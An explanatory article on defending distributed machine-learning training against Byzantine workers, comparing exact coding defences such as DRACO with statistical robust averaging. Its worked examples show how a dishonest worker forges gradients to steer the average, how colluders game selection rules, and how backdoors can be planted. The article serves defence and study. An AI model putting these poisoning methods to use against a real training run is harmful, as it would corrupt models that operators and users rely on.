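# Exact and statistical defences against poisoning in distributed machine learning

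## Distributed training and dishonest workers

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Large models need it because a single machine would take far too long to train them and often cannot hold them. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 405B on 16,384 graphics processors, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues note in *Agora* (2026). The finished model depends on numbers from every machine, so one machine that sends wrong numbers, through a fault or tampering, can spoil it. An exact defence recovers the update that honest machines would have produced, so the model comes out the same with or without the attack. A statistical defence only limits how far the attack can move the update.

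### One step of training

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. A loss function scores how badly the model does on an example, such as a sentence or a labelled picture. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry shows which way to change its parameter to reduce the loss. Most training uses mini-batch stochastic gradient descent, which averages the gradients over a random batch of examples, moves the parameters a little way against that average, and repeats with a new batch.

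An average over a batch splits easily into pieces, which is why many machines can share the work. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the usual round. A central server sends the current parameters to n workers. Each worker computes the gradient on its own share of the batch and reports it. The server then averages the reports and updates the model:

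w_new = w − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here w stands for the parameters, gᵢ for worker i's report, and γ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. If the shares are equal in size, the average of the reports equals the average over the whole batch, so the n machines together take the same step as one large machine would, apart from rounding. The next round starts from w_new, so an error in one round carries over into all later rounds.

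Real systems vary this pattern. Workers may hold different parts of the model instead of complete copies, or take several steps on their own before reporting the total change. But nearly all of these systems still use a plain average somewhere, which dishonest workers can very easily shift.

### What one false report can do

In a small example, five workers train a model with two parameters. Honest workers would report the gradients (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.1), (1.1, 1.9) and (0.9, 2.2), which average to (1.0, 2.0). If the parameters are (3, 3) and the learning rate is 0.1, the update changes them to (2.9, 2.8).

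Suppose an attacker controls the fifth worker and wants the average to be (−1, −2), the opposite of the honest average. The other four reports add up to (4.1, 7.8). All five must add up to (−5, −10), so the fifth worker reports the difference, (−9.1, −17.8). The server averages the five reports, gets (−1, −2) and moves the parameters to (3.1, 3.2), which raises the loss.

With n workers, a dishonest worker can make the average equal any target U by reporting n·U minus the sum of the other reports. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one dishonest worker can also force any output under every rule that multiplies each report by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results. Giving a suspect worker less weight does not help, because the attacker can send a proportionally larger vector. A weight of zero would help, but the server would already have to know which worker is dishonest.

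The false report above is about nine times as long as an honest one, and a server could reject it for its size alone. A more patient attacker would shift the average only slightly, for example from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.0, 2.1), by having the fifth worker report (0.9, 2.7) instead of (0.9, 2.2). A server that has only the five reports has little reason to judge this one false, because gradients from different examples differ anyway.

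### The Byzantine worker

Researchers call a worker that may report anything at all a Byzantine worker. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which several divisions of an army surround a city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish".

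Distributed training with a server is easier than the Byzantine generals problem in one respect. A traitorous general can tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat, which causes much of the difficulty. A worker reports to only one server, so it cannot send conflicting messages to different recipients, and most of the literature assumes that the server is reliable.

Faulty behaviour by a worker is called "Byzantine" whether the cause is malice or a temporary malfunction (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, 2022). One such malfunction, a practical concern in large data centres, is silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong result without triggering an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's count of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of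 training, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

Ma and colleagues also measured how such faults affect training. They paired each of fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy machine running exactly the same training. The largest gradient error on any machine at any step was only about 5% of the length of the true gradient. Over many steps, though, these small errors made the parameters on the faulty machines drift away from those on the healthy ones, while the pretraining loss stayed much the same, so the loss curve may not reveal such faults.

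Research on deliberate attacks assumes a powerful attacker. In *DRACO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) assume that dishonest workers have unlimited computing power, the entire data set, the training algorithm and full knowledge of any defence. Blanchard and colleagues also let them see the honest workers' reports, which the arithmetic in the example requires. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) gives a faulty machine complete knowledge of the system. Few real attackers have all of this, but researchers assume it because a guarantee against the strongest attacker also covers weaker ones and still holds if someone publishes the server's code. The theory does, however, limit the number of dishonest workers to at most f out of n.

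Those f workers may also collude, and collusion can defeat rules that stop a single attacker. Suppose that instead of averaging, the server picks the report with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Three honest workers report 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for a model with a single parameter. One dishonest worker reports 101, which the server will never choose, only to pull the mean of all the reports away from 1. A second dishonest worker reports 26, which is exactly the mean of the five numbers. The mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks 26. Blanchard and colleagues describe the general form of this attack, in which all the colluding workers but one send reports that won't be chosen, so that the server chooses the last one's report.

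### What attackers want and how they get it

An attacker's crudest aim is to make training fail. Reversing the average at every step, as in the example, achieves this, but the operator will see the loss climb and can stop the run. Merely lowering the model's accuracy is less conspicuous. Both are untargeted attacks, because the attacker does not care which inputs the model gets wrong. Such attacks can be easy to carry out. *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (2023) mentions two methods, sending random noise in place of an update and training on randomly altered labels, and neither requires knowledge of the training data as a whole.

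A targeted attack aims at particular outputs. The best-known case is the backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as a normal one. Some targeted attacks need no trigger. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), the attacker tries to make the trained model misclassify a chosen set of unaltered inputs with high confidence while still scoring well on test data.

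*XFED* (2026) ranks untargeted attacks as the graver threat because they can cripple a model entirely. This ranking is debatable, since a crippled model fails its tests and nobody deploys it, while a model with a backdoor passes. Targeted attacks may also need fewer dishonest workers, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), because the attacker wants a narrower result.

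Whatever the aim, an attacker can pursue it in two ways. In false computation, the worker receives good data but reports something other than the gradient on that data. In data poisoning, the worker computes the gradient correctly but on corrupt data, such as pictures of dogs that someone has relabelled as cats. Data poisoning may not require a worker, since it can be enough to plant material where the operator will collect it.

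An attacker who controls a worker gains more from false computation than from poisoning data, because the worker can send any vector, including the one that poisoned data would have produced. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* makes this point about false labels, and *XFED* adds that data poisoning has done little to lower a shared model's overall accuracy. False computation and data poisoning still need separate treatment, because an honest worker that repeats a computation on poisoned data gets the same poisoned answer.

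### Who can recompute whose work

Apart from using better components, the only way Lamport and colleagues knew to build a reliable computer was to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. They required all the working processors to start from the same input. In distributed training, that input is the current parameters and a share of the data. The workers receive the parameters anyway, so whether anyone can check a worker's report by repeating the computation depends largely on who has the data, which differs across three settings.

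In a data centre, one owner holds all the data and machines, so any machine can redo another's work. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the training system immediately and deterministically replayed any step whose measurements looked suspicious, and compared checksums from the individual chips. It replayed about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of the replays exposed real hardware corruption, or roughly one in 6,700 steps overall. Engineers could then exclude the faulty chip within minutes, whereas finding one in earlier runs had sometimes taken many hours.

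Replaying training steps only when something looks wrong misses faults that raise no suspicion. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped chosen bits inside small language models during training. Errors in the queries and keys, which a model uses to work out which words to attend to, barely disturbed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. Xia and colleagues therefore compute that part twice at every step and only monitor the rest, and the whole scheme adds between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. It defends against accidental faults, because the same machine does both computations on the assumption that a transient fault will not strike twice in the same way. An attacker in control of the machine could give the same false answer both times, so a different machine has to do the checking.

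Having every machine repeat all the work would take far too much computation. Blanchard and colleagues object that it defeats the purpose of distributing the work.

A federation is a group of members, such as hospitals or mobile phone owners, who train a shared model without handing over their data. Each member computes on its own records and sends only the result to a server. Nobody else can recompute that result because nobody else has the records, and keeping them private is usually the reason for having a federation. The server also cannot be sure what an honest result looks like, since one hospital's patients may differ considerably from another's. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists the use of redundancy in federations as an open problem and gives the extra communication as the difficulty. Privacy seems the harder obstacle, because another member would need a copy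 of the data to repeat the computation.

In open training over the internet, strangers contribute their own machines, and the data are usually public. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that trained a model with 72 billion parameters and let anyone with enough hardware join. The organisers host the data and assign each participant a portion, so in principle anybody with comparable hardware can repeat a participant's work, but this requires 30 training steps on at least eight high-end processors for every report. The run instead uses a test that takes less computation. A validator, a machine that scores the participants, applies some of the reported updates and measures on small batches whether the loss falls. It marks a participant down if the update helps more on random data than on the participant's assigned data, which suggests that the participant has not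 done its own share. The system also rescales the updates by their median length, so that no single one can dominate, and then averages them. These measures establish that an update is useful and of moderate size, but not that it is the update an honest participant would have sent.

Pluralis Research used more ordinary hardware for the system that Avraham and colleagues describe. Its run lasted 40 days and drew on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, which joined 669 times and left 607 times. The operator has no privileged access to these machines, although it verifies each one's software package before admitting it. Recomputation is awkward here even with public data, because each worker holds one section of the model, keeps its parameter gradients to itself and updates its parameters independently between occasional rounds of averaging. Two honest workers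 with the same section will therefore usually have slightly different parameters and give slightly different answers to the same input.

*SENTINEL* (2026) argues that redesigning such a system so that workers repeat each other's computations exactly would slow it enough to cancel the main benefit of distributing the work. The paper instead proposes a lighter form of checking for models split up in this way.

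How much overhead is worth accepting depends on whether the server needs the exact result of honest training or only something near it. Chen and colleagues require the true sum of the gradients, whatever the dishonest workers send, so that the model is identical to one trained with every worker reporting correctly. Blanchard and colleagues require only a vector that on average points in roughly the direction of the true gradient and does not vary too wildly. Relaxing the requirement does not help in the Byzantine generals problem, where Lamport and colleagues proved that agreeing on a time of attack to within ten minutes takes just as many loyal generals as agreeing exactly. It does help in distributed training, because an exact answer requires repeated work on shared data, while an approximate one can do without either.

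## What an exact guarantee and a statistical guarantee promise

Suppose five workers train a model with a single parameter, and their correct gradients at some step are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.7. The fifth worker is dishonest and may report any number instead of 1.7. The right answer for the server could be 1.1, the mean of all five correct gradients, which it would have used if every worker had been honest. It could also be 0.95, the mean of the four honest workers' gradients.

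An exact defence has to produce 1.1, while a statistical defence only has to produce a value near 0.95. The table compares an exact defence with the plain mean and with the median (the middle value of the five reports), which is one of the simplest statistical defences.

| Fifth worker's report | Plain mean | Median | Exact defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (correct) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
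| 100 | 20.76 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

A report of 100 badly distorts the mean but hardly affects the median. A report of 0.7 looks ordinary, and the median handles it no better than the mean does. Even when the fifth worker reports its true value, the median gives 1.0 instead of 1.1 because it ignores how far 1.7 is from the other values.

No rule that uses only these five reports can reliably recover the right mean of 1.1. If the fifth worker's correct gradient had been 0.7, five honest workers would have sent 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.7, and the right mean would have been 0.9. The server receives the same five numbers when the correct gradient is 1.7 and the worker lies. It cannot tell the two cases apart unless another worker has also computed the fifth share. Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, therefore minimise the total loss of the honest workers, although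 they treat the total loss of all n workers as the ideal objective. Most work on statistical defences does the same.

### The exact guarantee

Chen and colleagues state the exact guarantee for a batch split into n shares with gradients g₁ to gₙ. Each worker computes the gradients of one or more shares and combines them into a single vector zⱼ. An honest worker sends zⱼ, and a dishonest one sends zⱼ + eⱼ, where eⱼ can be any vector. The server then applies a function D, the decoder, to everything it has received. The defence tolerates f dishonest workers if

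D(z₁ + e₁, …, zₙ + eₙ) = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

for every choice of errors in which at most f of the eⱼ differ from zero. Dividing by n gives the mean. The condition rules out giving each share to just one worker, and DRACO meets it by having several workers compute every share.

The definition involves no probabilities and makes no assumptions about the data, the loss or the size of the errors. It holds whatever the attacker knows, because the equation covers even the worst possible error. The limit of f applies to each step separately, so the dishonest workers can change between steps. If f + 1 reports are wrong in a step, the guarantee fails completely for that step, and the model may differ from then on.

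Leaving rounding aside, this equation implies that the defended run and the honest run produce identical models after any number of steps. Both runs start from the same parameters w₀ and draw the same batch. The decoder returns the correct sum, so both make the same update and arrive at the same w₁. The honest workers therefore start the second step from the parameters they would have had without an attack, and the same argument applies to each later step.

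Convergence proofs carry over for the same reason. Such a proof shows that the sequence w₀, w₁, w₂, … approaches a good model under certain conditions, and the defended run produces the same sequence. Nobody has to redo the proof for a new training method, provided the method needs only sums that the workers can compute in pieces. Chen and colleagues list gradient descent, coordinate descent (which updates some of the parameters at a time) and accelerated methods among those that qualify. The defended run also has any failings of the honest one, so if the learning rate is so high that honest training diverges, defended training diverges in the same way.

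### The statistical guarantee

A statistical defence replaces the mean with a robust averaging rule F. The usual way to state its guarantee comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, who call a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors x₁ to xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i in S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

Here x̄_S is the mean of the |S| vectors in S, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and that mean. The right side is the robustness coefficient κ times the variance of the vectors in S. The inequality has to hold for every set S of n − f vectors because the server does not know which n − f workers are honest.

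In the five-worker example, the honest reports 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 have a variance of 0.0125. Whatever the fifth worker sends, the median stays between 0.9 and 1.0, so it is never more than 0.05 from the honest mean. Its squared error is therefore at most 0.0025, a fifth of the variance. The median's κ is larger than a fifth because it has to cover all possible sets of reports, not just this one. No κ works for the plain mean, because a single report can increase its error without limit. If the fifth worker sends 100, the mean's squared error is about 31,000 times the variance.

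The bound depends on how much the honest workers disagree. If all four had reported 0.95, the variance would be zero and the rule would have to return exactly 0.95. The more their data differ, the further a dishonest worker can move the result without breaking the guarantee. A κ of zero would prevent this, but no rule can achieve it when f is at least one.

Robust averaging changes the result even when nobody attacks, as the first row of the table shows. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes this bias as an unavoidable consequence of the rule's ability to defend against attacks. A run with a statistical defence can therefore differ from the honest run at the first step, even if every worker is honest.

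Convergence proofs for the honest run no longer apply directly, because they assume correct gradients (or at least gradients that are correct on average). Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, show that robust averaging amounts to ordinary training with an inexact gradient, whose squared error is at most

κG² + κB² · ‖true gradient‖²

where the true gradient is the mean over the honest workers. G and B describe how much the honest workers' gradients differ from one another. G measures the part of the disagreement that remains even where the true gradient is zero, and B the part that grows with the true gradient. Proofs that tolerate errors of this form do exist, so a designer can often borrow one instead of starting from nothing.

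How much error is tolerable, however, depends on the training method. Plain gradient descent works as long as κB² is below 1. Accelerated methods reuse the direction of earlier steps to make faster progress, but earlier proofs for them required κB² to be below about 1/c, where c is the condition number, the ratio between the loss function's steepest and gentlest curvature. Gaucher and colleagues raise this limit to about 1/√c for one accelerated method. For a condition number of 10,000, the limit rises from about 0.0001 to about 0.01, ignoring constant factors. An exact defence leaves no such error, so the standard proof for the accelerated method holds unchanged.

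### The same minimiser in the end

Chen and colleagues call a model "identical" if it matches the honest run at every step. Other researchers use "exact" for weaker guarantees, including one that concerns only the final output of training. In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) say that an algorithm has exact fault-tolerance if its output minimises the total loss of the honest workers. The algorithm may reach that output by a quite different path from the honest run's, and the output need not reflect the dishonest workers' data at all.

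This is impossible in general because the server cannot tell who is honest. Gupta and Vaidya showed that it is possible exactly when the workers' losses satisfy a condition they named 2f-redundancy. This condition requires the total loss of every group of n − 2f workers to have the same minimisers as the total loss of every group of n − f workers that contains it. A worker's loss here means the one it would use if it were honest.

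Suppose a server is fitting a straight line to points held by five workers, one each, and the true points (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8) all lie on y = 2x. If one worker may be dishonest, n − 2f is three, and any three of the points determine the line. The server can look for four points on a common line and ignore the remaining one. If two workers may be dishonest, n − 2f is one, and one point does not determine a line. The last two workers could report (3, 3) and (4, 4), which lie on y = x together with the honest point (0, 0). The server then has three points on each line and cannot tell which line is correct.

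Gupta and Vaidya's proof that the condition is necessary uses the same kind of ambiguity. They assume that the losses are differentiable and convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips). Suppose an algorithm always finds the honest minimiser, and the server receives n plausible losses. The server receives the same losses whether every worker is honest or worker i has made up its loss, so the output x must minimise both the sum of all n losses and the sum of the other n − 1. The gradient of each sum is zero at x, and subtracting one from the other shows that the gradient of worker i's loss is also zero there. The same holds for every i, so x minimises each worker's loss. The workers must therefore all share a minimiser, and further steps of the proof show that any n − 2f of them must be enough to identify it.

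The condition is also sufficient, because the server can search for a group of n − f workers whose losses are mutually consistent. Any such group contains at least n − 2f honest workers, who are enough to determine the answer under 2f-redundancy. The dishonest members cannot move the group's minimiser without creating an inconsistency that the search would detect.

Under 2f-redundancy, losing a dishonest worker's share does no harm, because the two targets in the opening example, all five workers or just the honest four, would have the same minimiser. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2022), in *Impact of redundancy in resilient distributed optimization and learning*, contrast this with the redundancy that repetition and coding schemes create by assigning the same work several times. Redundancy in the losses needs no extra computation by the workers, but the operator has to be lucky or careful with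 the data, whereas repetition works for any data.

### Why the condition had to be relaxed

Real data rarely satisfy 2f-redundancy. If each point in the line example has a small measurement error, any three points give a slightly different line from any four, and the condition fails. Liu and colleagues cite such noise, and the different kinds of data that workers usually hold, as reasons for relaxing the condition. They note that it holds if every worker's data come from the same distribution, but this applies to the average loss over the entire distribution. Two workers with a thousand examples each from that distribution will still have slightly different minimisers.

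Liu and colleagues therefore require only an approximate answer. An algorithm is (f, ε)-resilient if, despite up to f dishonest workers, its output lies within a distance ε of a minimiser of the total loss of every set of n − f honest workers. Setting ε to zero recovers exact fault-tolerance, at least for deterministic algorithms. The definition covers every such set, not just the full set of honest workers, because there may be fewer than f dishonest workers and the server does not know how many there are.

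The robustness coefficient κ limits the error of one averaging step, whereas ε limits the error of the finished model. Liu and colleagues measure the finished model's error by its distance from the minimiser, because multiplying every loss by ten multiplies the gradients by ten but does not move the minimiser. Distance can mislead for neural networks, however, because swapping two units within a layer, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the model's behaviour. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks* by measuring how far the model's loss on the honest workers' data exceeds the lowest possible loss.

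The matching condition on the data, (2f, ε)-redundancy, requires the minimisers for any n − 2f workers to lie within ε of those for any group of n − f workers that contains those n − 2f. Gupta, Liu and Vaidya (2021) point out in *Redundancy in cost functions for Byzantine fault-tolerant federated learning* that every set of workers satisfies this condition for some ε. Therefore, ε measures how much redundancy is missing.

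If we treat the five numbers from the opening example as the workers' measurements, and each worker's loss is the squared distance between the parameter and its measurement, then the minimiser for any group is the group's mean. The largest gap is between the mean of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which is 0.9, and the mean of those three and 1.7, which is 1.1, so ε is 0.2.

Liu and colleagues proved that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than this ε. To see why, suppose that the fourth worker is now the dishonest one and reports 0.1 instead of 1.1. The server receives 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.7. The honest mean is 1.1 if the false report is 0.1, and 0.7 if it is 1.7. Any answer is at least 0.2 away from one of these means, and the safest choice is 0.9, halfway between them.

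They also proved that an error of at most 2ε is always achievable. For each group of n − f workers, their algorithm finds a minimiser and measures the largest distance from it to the minimiser of any smaller group of n − 2f inside it. It then outputs the minimiser of the group for which this distance is smallest. That distance is at most ε, because it is at most ε for any wholly honest group. The chosen group shares at least n − 2f honest members with any group of n − f honest workers, so its minimiser is within ε of the minimiser for those shared members, which is within ε of the honest answer. The total error is therefore at most 2ε. In the example, the groups with means 0.7 and 1.1 tie for the smallest distance, and choosing the wrong one gives an error of 0.4, exactly 2ε.

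The search is meant to show what is possible, not to be used in practice. With 100 workers, ten of them dishonest, it would have to examine about 17 trillion groups of 90. Liu and colleagues show that gradient descent with certain robust averaging rules also reaches an error proportional to ε, under stronger assumptions about the shape of the losses.

### Convergence with no leftover error

"Exact" can also describe whether the error vanishes as training continues. Allouah and colleagues analysed gradient descent with a robust averaging rule and a suitable learning rate. They proved that after T steps, the squared length of the honest workers' mean gradient, at the best model the server can pick from the run, is at most 4κG² plus a term proportional to 1/T. Longer training shrinks the 1/T term toward zero but does not reduce 4κG². Many papers call a method exact if it has no such leftover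 error, and inexact otherwise.

*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses "exact" in this sense for training without a central server, where machines communicate only with their neighbours. The machines first go through a period of ordinary robust training. Each then computes two gradients on set-aside data and sends them to its neighbours, which score one another and cut their links to any machine that looks suspicious. The remaining machines then train without robust averaging. The error falls towards zero at the same rate as in training with no dishonest machines, up to a constant factor.

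The guarantee holds only with high probability, and it assumes that all honest machines draw their data from the same distribution. It also models a dishonest machine as one whose data come from a different distribution, whereas a Byzantine worker may do anything. The check takes place once, before the main training, so a machine that cheated only afterwards would presumably go undetected.

If the honest workers agree, the leftover error can disappear even when the method doesn't identify the dishonest ones. In Allouah and colleagues' bound, this happens when G is zero. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines* (2022) gives a similar result for training on random batches. If the honest workers' data are homogeneous, the expected squared gradient falls towards zero in inverse proportion to the number of steps. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020)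 extends the idea to workers with different data, provided the model is overparameterised, meaning it has enough parameters to fit everyone's data at once. The workers' gradients may then differ during training but all vanish at the same point, so G is zero even though B is not. This is much the same as Gupta and Vaidya's requirement that the workers share a minimiser.

A run with no leftover error can still produce a different model from the honest run. The two models will usually differ at any finite step, and for a neural network the runs may never converge to the same parameters, because many parameter settings have a gradient of zero. An overparameterised network can fit all the honest data perfectly with many parameter settings, some of which may produce different behaviour on inputs that the honest data do not cover. An attacker who can influence which setting training reaches could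 still plant a backdoor that affects those inputs.

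## Recovering the honest gradient exactly by repeating work

An exact defence rules out such an attack, but several workers have to compute each gradient. The server needs 2f + 1 copies of every gradient if it can only compare the reports it has received, but f + 1 are enough if it can also query the workers and compute a few gradients itself when the reports differ.

### Why comparing reports takes 2f + 1 copies

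Suppose at most one worker is dishonest, and the server gives the same share of the batch to two workers. The model has a single parameter, and one worker reports a gradient of 3 while the other reports 5. One of them is lying, but the server can't tell which. If it gave the same share to a third worker, it could identify the correct gradient as the one reported by at least two workers, because the honest workers would agree.

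Chen and colleagues proved that the same problem arises for every f, however the workers encode their reports. Suppose only 2f workers compute a particular gradient, and split them into two teams of f, red and blue. In one case, the true gradient is a, and the red workers are dishonest and report what honest workers would report if it were b. In the other case, the true gradient is b, and the blue workers are dishonest and report as if it were a. In both cases the server receives red reports that fit b and blue reports that fit a, and the remaining workers' reports are the same because they never computed this gradient. The decoder must therefore give the same output in both cases, but the correct sums differ by b − a, so the output is wrong in at least one of them.

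The attackers can do this even if each report mixes several gradients together, because the theory assumes they know the data and the training algorithm. A single gradient with too few copies breaks the guarantee, so an operator cannot save work by repeating some gradients less than others, and the redundancy ratio r must be at least 2f + 1. Since a gradient cannot have more copies than there are workers, f can be at most (n − 1)/2, and at that limit every worker computes every gradient in the batch.

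Workers that merely fail to answer are easier to deal with. If up to f reports may be missing, f + 1 copies of each gradient guarantee that at least one arrives. Gradient coding, on which DRACO builds, began as a way to cope with slow workers, and researchers still develop it for that purpose, as in *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding* (2026). A false report does more damage than a missing one because the server cannot identify it. If it could, it could discard the report and treat it as missing.

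### The repetition code

DRACO achieves the minimum of 2f + 1 copies with either of two codes. A code specifies which gradients each worker computes, how the worker combines them into one report, and how the server decodes the reports. The repetition code divides the workers into n/r groups of r = 2f + 1 workers. Every worker in a group computes the same r gradients and reports the sum of those gradients.

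With six workers and f = 1, there are two groups of three. Workers 1, 2 and 3 each compute g₁, g₂ and g₃, while workers 4, 5 and 6 each compute g₄, g₅ and g₆. Suppose the six gradients are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.7 and 1.1. Each worker reports the sum of its three gradients, which should be 2.7 in the first group and 3.9 in the second. If worker 5 is dishonest and reports 3.8, the server receives 3.9, 3.8 and 3.9 from the second group. It takes the majority value, 3.9, adds the 2.7 from the first group and divides the total by six. The result is 1.1, the same mean that six honest workers would have produced.

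A report of 1,000 from worker 5 would not have changed the result either, because the vote counts only exact matches. Honest workers must therefore compute identical answers, which rounding can prevent on real hardware.

In the method Chen and colleagues use, the server finds the majority value in a group by reading through the reports once, keeping one candidate and a counter. The counter goes up by one when a report matches the candidate and down by one when it differs. When the counter is at zero, the next report becomes the new candidate. Each time the counter falls, two different reports in effect cancel out. A majority value has too many copies to be cancelled completely, so it is the candidate at the end. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of workers. The selection rule of Blanchard and colleagues compares every pair of reports, so its time grows with the square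 of that number.

Each worker still sends a single vector, so the reports are no larger than in ordinary training. But each of the six workers computes three gradients instead of one, for a total of 18 instead of six.

### The cyclic code

The repetition code needs n to be a multiple of 2f + 1, but the cyclic code works with any number of workers from 2f + 1 upwards. It arranges the n gradients in a circle, and each worker computes 2f + 1 consecutive gradients from a different starting point. With six workers and f = 1, worker 1 computes g₁, g₂ and g₃, worker 2 computes g₂, g₃ and g₄, and so on to worker 6, which computes g₆, g₁ and g₂. As in the repetition code, three workers compute each gradient.

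No two of these workers have the same assignment, so the server can't take a vote. Instead, each worker multiplies its gradients by fixed weights and sends the sum. The weights make honest reports fit a pattern that a false report breaks.

Four workers, one of them dishonest, are enough to show the pattern. DRACO's weights are complex numbers, but Jain, Maßny and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments*, note that the construction also works with real ones. Let each worker compute every gradient except the one with its own number, and let worker j multiply gᵢ by j − i. The honest reports are then:

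- Worker 1: −g₂ − 2g₃ − 3g₄
- Worker 2: g₁ − g₃ − 2g₄
- Worker 3: 2g₁ + g₂ − g₄
- Worker 4: 3g₁ + 2g₂ + g₃

Each report exceeds the one before it by g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄. On a graph of the reports against the workers' numbers, the points therefore lie on a straight line whose slope is the sum the server must recover.

If the gradients are 1, 2, 1 and 2, the honest reports are −10, −4, 2 and 8, and the slope is 6. Suppose worker 3 sends 3 instead of 2. The lines through workers 1 and 2, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4 all have a slope of 6, while the three lines that involve worker 3 have slopes of 6.5, 7 and 5. The server picks the line that passes through three of the four points. There can be only one, because two such lines would share at least two points and so be the same line.

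With more workers, the honest reports lie on a polynomial curve of degree n − 2f − 1 instead of a line. Any n − 2f honest reports determine the curve, and one of its coefficients is the true sum. The server could find the right curve by trying every set of n − 2f workers, but with 45 workers, five of them dishonest, there are about 3.2 billion such sets.

DRACO finds the false reports much faster with a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of n numbers as a combination of n regular waves and gives the strength of each. The complex weights ensure that honest reports contain only n − 2f of these waves, whatever the gradients are. The other 2f have a strength of zero. A single false report adds a spike to the list, and a spike contains every wave. Decoding then takes four steps:

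1. The server reduces each report to a single number by multiplying its entries by random weights and adding them up. It uses the same weights for every worker and draws them after the reports arrive, since an attacker who knew them could design an error that they cancel.
2. It applies the transform to the n resulting numbers and looks at the 2f waves that should be absent. The honest gradients contribute nothing to these waves, so any strength there comes from the errors alone.
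3. It works out which workers' errors would produce those strengths.
4. It discards the reports of those workers and solves a set of linear equations for the weights that turn the remaining reports into g₁ + … + gₙ.

With six workers and f = 1, step 3 only requires comparing the strengths of the two waves that should be absent. These strengths are complex numbers, so each has a size and a direction. A false report from worker j gives them equal sizes but rotates the second relative to the first by j − 1 times 60 degrees. A rotation of zero therefore means that worker 1 sent the false report, while 180 degrees means that worker 4 did.

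When f is larger, several errors overlap. The server solves f linear equations to find a rule for calculating each wave's strength from the f strengths before it. It uses the rule to calculate the errors' contribution to all the other waves, then reverses the transform to get a list of the errors, with a zero for every honest worker.

The random weights in step 1 could cancel an error, but this has probability zero, so Chen and colleagues say that the cyclic code works "with probability 1". This holds in exact arithmetic, but rounding weakens it in practice. Complex-valued reports could also double the amount of data to send, so the workers pack half of the gradient's entries into the real parts and the other half into the imaginary parts.

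The repetition code sometimes tolerates more dishonest workers than its guarantee covers. In the example with six workers, it still gives the right answer if one worker in each group sends a false report. The cyclic code with f = 1 has only two absent waves, which is too few to locate two false reports wherever they come from.

### How fast DRACO was in 2018

Chen and colleagues tested both codes using 45 rented Amazon machines as workers and one more as the server. They trained two small networks on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and the larger image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs. They also trained a text classifier on 10,662 film reviews. At each of 10,000 steps, they chose one, three or five workers at random to be dishonest. Those workers sent either the true gradient multiplied by −100 or a vector with −100 in every entry. Errors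 this large are easy to notice, so they are a poor test of the defences that DRACO was compared with.

The main alternative tested was the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. When training a fully connected network on MNIST, DRACO's repetition code reached the chosen accuracies 2.2 to 6.1 times as fast as the geometric median. With ResNet-18 it was 2.6 to 5.5 times as fast up to an accuracy of 88%, and the geometric median never reached 90%. On the film reviews it was up to 19 times as fast. In every comparison, the cyclic code was somewhat slower than the repetition code but faster than the geometric median. Plain averaging sometimes failed with a single dishonest worker.

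For ResNet-152, a much deeper network, the experimenters also measured how long each part of a training step took. These are the average times in seconds with five dishonest workers sending the constant vector:

| Method | Computing | Communicating | Encoding | Decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1.64 | 27.99 | 0 | 0.09 | 29.72 |
| Geometric median | 1.72 | 39.74 | 0 | 212.31 | 253.77 |
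| Repetition code | 20.81 | 39.36 | 0.24 | 7.74 | 68.15 |
| Cyclic code | 23.08 | 39.36 | 5.94 | 6.64 | 75.02 |

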